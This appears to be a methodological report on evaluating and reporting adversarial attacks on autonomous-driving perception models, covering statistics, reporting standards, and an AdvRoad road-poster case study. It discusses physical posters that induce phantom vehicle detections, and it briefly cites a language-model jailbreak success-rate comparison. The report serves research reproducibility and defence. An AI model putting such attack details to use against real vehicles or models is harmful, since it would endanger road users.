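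Training data can change a detector's score under attack even if its clean accuracy stays the same. When Winter's team fine-tuned YOLOv3 on unaltered VOC photographs, its clean mAP stayed at 75.8, but its score under EBAD at ε = 10 more than doubled. This may be partly because the attacked images were made for the original detector.

Models with the same name can also have different weights, as the two versions of YOLOv3 showed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries sometimes update these weights. They rewrote TOG for MMDetection and ran it on COCO for ten steps at 10/255, which left YOLOv3 with about 21 mAP. Chow and colleagues had reported 0.6 mAP on VOC after ten steps with a slightly smaller budget. The two tests used different images, weights and attack code.

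### Small samples

Chance alone can produce large differences when there are few trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured success rate, $n$ the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. If one attack succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If another succeeds in 14 of 20, its interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The measured rates are 90% and 70%, but the intervals overlap considerably, and the data don't establish that one attack is better. With 100 trials each, the same rates would give intervals of 83% to 94% and 60% to 78%, which don't overlap.

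For the production cars described earlier, most combinations of sign and car had no successes in three runs. The Wilson interval for 0 of 3 extends to 56%.

Some recent attack papers report such intervals. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which studies attacks on language models that accept images, reports them for 100 trials per model and advises caution in interpreting a lead of 85% to 84%. Repeating a test with new random seeds doesn't add independent images. *ARMOR++* runs each attack with three seeds but counts each image once when it calculates the interval.

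### Frames from the same drive

These intervals assume independent trials, but frames from one drive are not independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out, for LiDAR detection, that even the labelled frames in nuScenes, which are half a second apart, show the same objects from nearly the same position.

A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

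$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same scene. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. For a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 470 independent trials. A success rate of 92% would then have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if one treats the frames as independent. If all the frames of a scene succeed or fail together, there are only 150 trials and the margin is 4.3 points.

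The error from treating scans as independent can be larger in a long recording. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on errors in estimates of a vehicle's position, gives an example of 1,000 scans with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours. The correct confidence interval is thirteen times as wide as the one calculated by assuming the scans are independent.

Resampling whole scenes removes the need to estimate the correlation. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws 150 nuScenes scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the evaluated frames of each and recalculates the score. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The method also works for mAP, which has no simple count of successes. Scenes from the same drive can still resemble each other, so *When the Score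 Becomes the Target* (2026) also resamples whole driving logs. For four of the changes it measures, the resulting interval includes zero.

### Paired tests on the same images

Researchers can detect smaller differences between two attacks by running both on the same images. Some images are easier to attack than others, and a paired test removes most of this variation from the comparison.

Suppose that attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images and attack B on 50. The separate intervals overlap, but the pairs contain more information:

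| Pattern | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same images | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 |
| Often different images | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives its statistic as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

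where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of images on which only one of the two attacks succeeds. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 7.1 for the upper row and 2.0 for the lower one, so the same success rates of 60% and 50% are good evidence for A in one case and weak evidence in the other. For frames from the same drives, the test again needs whole scenes as units, for example by resampling scenes and computing the difference between A and B each time.

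A difference that is not significant doesn't show that two attacks are equally strong. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of streamed 3D scenes, sets a margin for differences too small to matter and calls two methods equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that margin.

### Whether two rates estimate the same thing

More data doesn't make two success rates comparable if they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. They treat each success rate as an estimate of a probability defined by the attacker's goals, the conditions and the rule for success. A comparison is sound if those probabilities are worth comparing and both tests measure them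 accurately.

In one example, a paper reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack sampled 392 responses for each request and kept the most promising, while the rival had only one. A request that succeeds just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Because the two attacks had different numbers of attempts, the comparison would have been unfair even with narrow confidence intervals around both rates.

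A success rate for cars within 20 m in daylight and one for all objects in COCO photographs estimate different probabilities. Both can be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show which attack is stronger or which detector is safer.

Their other condition concerns errors in judging success. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

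where TPR is the share of real successes that the rule counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In a driving test, the rule that matches boxes to objects plays this role. Suppose that an attack truly hides half of the pedestrians from each of two detectors, and the rule recognises all of these successes. If it also wrongly counts 5% of the failures for one detector and 30% for the other, whose boxes tend to break into pieces, the measured rates are 52.5% and 65%. Using the same rule for both detectors therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

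Chouldechova and colleagues call comparable probabilities a necessary condition for a valid comparison, and the two conditions together sufficient. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most comparisons between papers on driving perception. That seems too strict when every known difference puts the more successful attack at a disadvantage. If one attack succeeds more often than another on the same model and images, despite a smaller budget and a stricter rule for success, it is very probably the stronger attack.

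### What published papers can still provide

Rankings within one study are usually the most reliable result, because the images, weights and scoring are the same. They apply only to the attacks in that study, as the reversed rankings of LiDAR detectors showed. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of seven detectors, a small YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the largest fall when the attacker knew the model (43.38%) and the smallest average fall when the attacks were generated on other models (4.41%).

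DETR's mAP fell the least under white-box attack, by 8.01%, but this is poor evidence of robustness. An attack computed on RetinaNet lowered DETR's mAP by 8.81%, so access to DETR evidently helped EBAD little. In the test by Winter and colleagues, the AFOG attack cut DETR's score to about a sixth of its clean value before the images were resized, though with a budget three times as large.

Agreement between studies can also be useful when their numbers are not comparable. Winter and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both find that EBAD images made on older detectors do less damage to newer ones. Performance fell by 4.5% for DINO in one study and 4.1% for the largest Grounding DINO in the other, while most older detectors that weren't used to make the images lost well over 10%. This supports the claim that these attacks transfer less well to newer detectors, but doesn't show how newer detectors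 would perform against attacks designed for them.

Results at several budgets are easier to reuse than a single rate. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) recommend curves of accuracy against ε because an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at another. Readers can also use a curve to estimate values between the tested budgets. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's Faster R-CNN lost 38% of its mAP at 4/255 and 86% at 8/255, so it probably lost half at about 5/255. The area under the curve summarises all the budgets, but Cinà and colleagues warn that it depends on clean accuracy, so it doesn't compare models fairly. To compare attacks on the same model, they measure how far each attack's curve lies from the best result that any tested attack achieved at each budget.

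If both papers split their results by object size or class, a reader can make a similar correction by applying each paper's rates for those groups to the same mix of objects. In the earlier example of 40% and 60%, this would put the stronger attack ahead again. The correction can't account for differences within each group, such as distance or lighting.

Running the released code on common images and weights solves more of these problems, and gives the paired outcomes that most papers leave out. Seven of the twelve attacks in Winter's list have public code, including PhantomSponges but not ASC. But public code doesn't always run. Nguyen and colleagues marked twelve attacks in their survey as open source but tested only five, mostly because the code for the rest was outdated or its software requirements weren't clearly described. For TOG and DPatch, they used rewritten versions.

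A reimplemented attack can be much weaker than the original. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of Auto-PGD on small photographs from CIFAR-10. An attack scored 100% if it matched the best known result at every perturbation budget. The AdvLib version scored 90.9%, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 26%. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. The survey's DPatch attack came from the same toolbox and lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by only 6.37%, but the more obvious reason for the small drop is that it ran for ten steps, compared with up to 200,000 in the original work.

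Most of these corrections are impossible if a paper gives only an overall success rate and neither its code nor its outputs are available. A reader can't work out how many objects the detector had already missed, how the successes were spread over scenes, or which images two attacks had in common. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough. Even complete records from COCO wouldn't give a success rate for street scenes, because that requires running the attack on driving data.

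## What a reproducible report must state

To repeat an attack on a driving model, a second team needs the same weights, the same images, the exact rule for success and many smaller settings. Researchers and standards bodies have published lists of what to report or test, but few of the items cover errors specific to object detection, and the official documents give little numerical guidance.

### Two proposals from researchers

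Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a checklist for papers on defences, because other researchers had quickly refuted most of the defences proposed until then. Among other things, it asks authors to:

- state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, since otherwise no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness
- report accuracy on clean data
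- plot the attack's success rate against the budget, up to a budget at which it always succeeds
- check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate
- list all the settings of each attack
- release the code and the exact model they tested, with a one-line script that runs it on an input

Releasing the code and model saves other researchers a great deal of work. A group that tested the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

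The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

The checklist is also written for classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong, so it has no item for IoU, confidence thresholds or phantom objects. Only a footnote mentions that papers differ on whether the model must classify the clean input correctly for an attack to count. In tests of detectors, that choice can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

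Researchers also have different incentives when they propose an attack rather than a defence, because a lenient success rule or a missing control makes an attack look good, whereas a weak attack makes a defence look good. Carlini and colleagues list random noise as a check for special cases, but a paper that presents a new patch or poster should include a random pattern of the same size in its main test.

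Gupta and Passerone cover a wider range of attacks on connected and autonomous vehicles. They distinguish eight kinds, including evasion (altering the input to a trained model), data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model extraction (copying a model through its outputs). They propose a framework of candidate datasets, metrics and evaluation protocols for standardised tests, and describe it as a direction for future research.

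They also describe "atomic road events", which are sudden, self-contained incidents such as an approaching ambulance, a jaywalking pedestrian or unplanned roadworks. Carlini's checklist has no equivalent item. Reporting such events would help readers judge how dangerous an error is. But results won't be comparable until researchers agree on which of the candidate datasets and metrics to use.

### What NIST and ISO prescribe

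In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a common vocabulary for attacks on AI models. They intend the report to inform other standards and later practice guides.

For evasion attacks, NIST (2025) calls for testing defences against strong adaptive attacks and refers readers to outside guidelines for doing so. Its sections classifying and describing these attacks prescribe no metric, perturbation budget or pass mark.

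Listing what the attacker has access to is safer than using the label "white-box" alone, because the label's meaning varies. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model, and a grey-box attacker as one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. PGD needs only the model and its parameters, yet researchers routinely call it a white-box attack.

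ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related AI systems in series-production road vehicles. It addresses the risk that a vehicle behaves unsafely because, for example, an AI model's output isn't good enough. Its contents list includes clauses on quantitative targets and on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design". The August 2024 draft also has a clause on virtual and physical testing and an annex of typical performance metrics. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

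No clause title in the draft mentions adversarial attacks. The titles suggest that developers derive metrics and thresholds for their own system instead of looking up fixed values, although the text of the clauses may still contain some.

Two other documents deal with attacks more directly. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, lists attack techniques that need no knowledge of the model, such as the Square Attack. It also lists criteria for an adequate test, including neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the test inputs activate. High coverage doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 has one clause on measuring adversarial robustness and another on assessing robustness by drops in performance.

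Requiring authors to report their settings in a common form would be more useful at this stage than setting a single official ε. At 8/255, nearly all the camera-based 3D detectors tested in 2023 score close to zero, and ε does not apply to a poster on the road.

### A reporting table

The following table combines the items from Carlini's checklist that apply to attacks with those that matter most in tests of driving perception.

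| Item | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | "White-box" may or may not include the training data and the defence. |
| Model version and weights | One attack left two versions of YOLOv3 with mAPs of 1.88 and 59.47. |
| Image identifiers | Other teams need them for paired tests and to group frames by scene. |
| Budget with its unit, measured on the saved file at original size | Rounding and resizing can remove most of a perturbation. |
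| Success formula and thresholds | The same outputs can give success rates of 50% or 80%. |
| Clean result | It shows which errors the model makes without an attack. |
| Steps, restarts and queries | A longer search can find a stronger attack within the same budget. |
| Controls | Random paint alone cut one detector's recall by 43%. |
| Uncertainty | A thousand frames from a few drives are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate scenes. |
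| Transfer matrix | An average can include the source model's own white-box result. |
| Code and perturbed data | A rewritten attack can be much weaker than the original. |

A report should list an image-wide attack separately if it works only on decimal pixel values inside the software. For a printed object, the perturbation budget includes its physical size and where it may be placed, and the saved file should be the rendered image.

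Not every item applies to every study. If a study didn't test transfer, the report can state "not tested", which is more informative than leaving out the line.

### AdvRoad as a test case

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* reports controls, several success thresholds and many training details for AdvRoad, its road-poster attack, so it is a good study to try the table on.

The attack has two stages. The first uses more than 2,000 drone photographs of roads to train a generator that turns random numbers into posters resembling a road surface. The second adjusts the random numbers to make the poster more effective in one recorded scene. The attack succeeds in 62.6% of attempts on nuScenes against the camera-based 3D detector BEVDet with a ResNet-50 backbone. An attempt succeeds if the detector predicts an object within 2 m of the poster's centre.

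The last column below lists details that the paper and its supplement do not give. The authors' linked code may supply some of them.

| Item | What the authors report | What a second team would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The detector's gradients, its training data and the recorded scene | Whether the second stage optimises the poster at the same positions as the test |
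| Model and weights | BEVDet with ResNet-50, 704 × 256 input, 20 epochs of training | The exact weights |
| Images | 1,000 frames from the nuScenes validation set, two positions in each | Which frames and positions |
| Budget | A poster of 2 × 4 m, 7 to 10 m from the car, within 5 degrees of its axis | How far the second stage may change the random numbers |
| Success | A prediction with confidence above 0.1, within 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 m of the poster's centre | Whether the class matters, and whether the distance includes height |
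| Clean result | mAP of 31.7 | Nothing important |
| Steps, restarts, queries | 16 epochs for the generator, then 30 updates per scene | The step size of the updates and any restarts |
| Controls | No poster, a random poster and photographs of real vehicles | Which photographs, and how the random poster looks |
| Uncertainty | 2,000 attempts, no interval | How results vary between scenes and training runs |
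| Transfer matrix | Six detectors, using only first-stage posters | Which images the team used to choose its ten best posters out of 500 |
| Code and data | A link to the code | Whether the weights, posters and attacked images are available |

The success rule is unusually well reported, since results at four distances show how much the choice of distance matters. The rate falls from 62.6% at 2 m to 23.3% at 0.5 m. The class is less clear, because the authors set the phantom object's category to "vehicle", but nuScenes detection has separate classes for cars, trucks and buses. A second team might count only phantom cars, or any phantom object, and get a different rate from the same outputs.

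The controls change how to interpret the headline figure. BEVDet reports an object near the chosen spot in 1.5% of attempts without a poster, 8.0% with a random poster and 30.4% with a flat photograph of a vehicle. A first-stage poster, which the attacker hasn't adapted to the scene, reaches 23.4%, less than the photograph. On a version of BEVDet that combines several frames (BEVDet4D with ResNet-50), the photograph scores 45.1% and the full attack 49.1%. AdvRoad's main advantage there, as its paper argues, is that the poster looks like road, whereas a driver would probably notice a picture of a car.

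BEVDet4D takes eight frames as input, and the paper doesn't specify whether the poster was rendered in all eight or only the current one. It also describes the error rate as exceeding 40%, although two of the six detectors stay below that (39.1% and 37.3%) even at the most lenient distance.

The budget covers the poster's appearance as well as its size. AdvPoster, an earlier attack from some of the same researchers, optimises the pixels directly and reaches 91.0% on BEVDet under the same settings for size and distance. AdvRoad scores 28 points lower because its poster has to look like a road. The size of that gap depends on the weight of the attack in the generator's training, which the authors report as 0.1, and on the limit for the random numbers in the second stage, which they don't report.

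The search also hadn't converged after 30 updates. Increasing the number to 50 raises the success rate on BEVDet from 62.6% to 67.0%, so the attack fails Carlini's test for convergence with less than double the steps. The 62.6% figure is therefore a lower bound on what the method can achieve.

The budget should refer to the saved image at its original size, as AdvRoad's visibility scores show. AdvRoad measures visibility with LPIPS, the perceptual distance between clean and altered images. A random poster scores about 0.21 in the tests of BEVDet but 0.13 in those of BEVFormer, although the choice of detector doesn't affect how visible a poster is to a driver. BEVDet takes images of 704 × 256 pixels and BEVFormer 800 × 480, so AdvRoad probably measured LPIPS on the resized images. On the original photographs, a given poster in a given position would have the same score for both detectors.

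If all 2,000 attempts were independent, the margin of error for the 62.6% success rate would be about 2 points. It would be nearly 8 points if all attempts in each of the 150 validation scenes succeeded or failed together. The true margin is probably in between, but a reader can't calculate it without results for each scene.

The team also printed a poster and filmed it. Camera-based 3D detectors depend on the camera's geometry, so the team first had to train a new detector for their own camera. The poster succeeded in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). Publishing these counts is good practice, but the results include no control without a poster, and the team doesn't report how many separate recordings the cases came from. The 49.4% also isn't a physical replication of the 62.6%, because the detector and the method of choosing the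 poster were different.

With this information, a second team could probably reproduce the ranking of the controls and the attack on BEVDet. Without the original weights and frames, they would match 62.6% within the margin of error only by chance.

### Tuning to a fixed budget

If every paper reported results for a 2 × 4 m poster, researchers would design attacks and defences for that size. A defence might then work at that size and fail against a slightly larger poster. Reporting a curve of success rate against poster size makes it harder to tune for a single size, and *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* includes the data for such a curve. The table gives the success rate on BEVDet for four of the six sizes.

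| Poster size | Within 2.0 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 3.0 m | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| 2.0 × 3.0 m | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| 2.0 × 4.0 m | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| 2.0 × 5.0 m | 67.6% | 23.1% |

A reader who saw only the result for the 2.0 × 4.0 m poster would miss the effects of width and length. Widening the poster from 1.5 × 3.0 m to 2.0 × 3.0 m raises the rate by 18 points. Lengthening it from 4 to 5 m adds only 5 points under the lenient rule and nothing under the strict one. The paper suggests that a very large poster makes it harder for the detector to place the phantom vehicle precisely.

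The curve would be more useful with a control at every size. The random poster comes in only one size, 2 × 4 m, so readers can't tell how much of the increase a larger random pattern would also have caused.

Curves don't prevent tuning to the dataset or to known attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, and that testing it with the same attack probably overstates its robustness. Benchmark organisers could keep some attacks and scenes secret until a round of testing ends, then publish them. They could also use later attacks to correct old scores, as RobustBench does for classifiers. Both options require someone to maintain the benchmark for years, which may be harder than agreeing on the rules.

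### Physical conditions

Nobody can fully standardise printing, light and viewing angle, and these conditions can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In the AdvRoad trials, the rate was 21 percentage points lower in shade than in sunlight. Winter and colleagues limit their benchmark to digital attacks without patches, which avoids the problem but leaves out attacks like AdvRoad.

The AdvRoad team found that anything that changed the poster's overall colour, such as lighting, the printer or a reflective surface, had a large effect on success. Wrinkles and partly covered areas usually only shifted the phantom object. A report on a similar trial should therefore describe the light, print material and camera in detail, but could treat small creases more briefly. The team printed its poster on cheap banner fabric and expects canvas to reproduce the colours better. It didn't test the poster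 in rain or at night, but suspects that it would work poorly in those conditions.

A simulator can repeat the same lighting and approach exactly, much as the virtual LiDAR framework does for objects on a car's roof. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that combines dangerous traffic situations with attacks on perception, including 23 digital attacks such as FGSM and PGD. A language model adds a road user whose behaviour threatens the tested car. The platform then adds background vehicles on paths that make a collision more likely.

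To make the test reproducible, the researchers would have to publish the finished scenario, because the language model might produce a different one next time. They would also have to run the scenario without the attack on perception, because the traffic alone is designed to cause collisions.

Simulation protocols make a test repeatable, but they don't show whether the simulated result holds on a road. A few physical trials with well-described conditions give better evidence about that than a larger simulation.

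### Releasing working attacks

A published attack can help someone who wants to cause harm, and the risk depends on the attack's form. Images with faint perturbations are of little use without access to a car's data stream, but anyone with a large printer can produce and use a full-resolution road poster.

The added risk may often be small. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. Attackers on the road might also prefer simple methods, such as covering a sign, although the phishing evidence is only loosely relevant.

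A particular poster may also fail on other cars. Posters made using BEVDet with a Swin-T backbone succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on BEVDet4D with the same backbone, but in only 10.5% on BEVDet4D with ResNet-50. This drop is only partly reassuring, because the team tested research models rather than production cars, and an attacker could try several posters.

Keeping an attack secret is a weak long-term defence. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A weakness in a perception model shared by a whole fleet meets neither condition. But a car maker may need months to retrain and test a model, and publishing a printable file of the attack during that time could do harm that a short delay would avoid.

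Staged release is a reasonable compromise. The authors could publish the scoring code, the image identifiers and the outcome of every attempt with the paper. That would be enough for readers to calculate other success rates, group the results by scene and compare two attacks on the same images. Affected manufacturers would receive the full-resolution patterns first, then researchers who agree not to pass them on, and everyone else after a fixed date.

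Outcome files can't prove that the attack worked as described, so at least one independent team should have early access to everything. If the authors also publish a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each withheld file, other researchers can later confirm that they received the patterns used in the original test.
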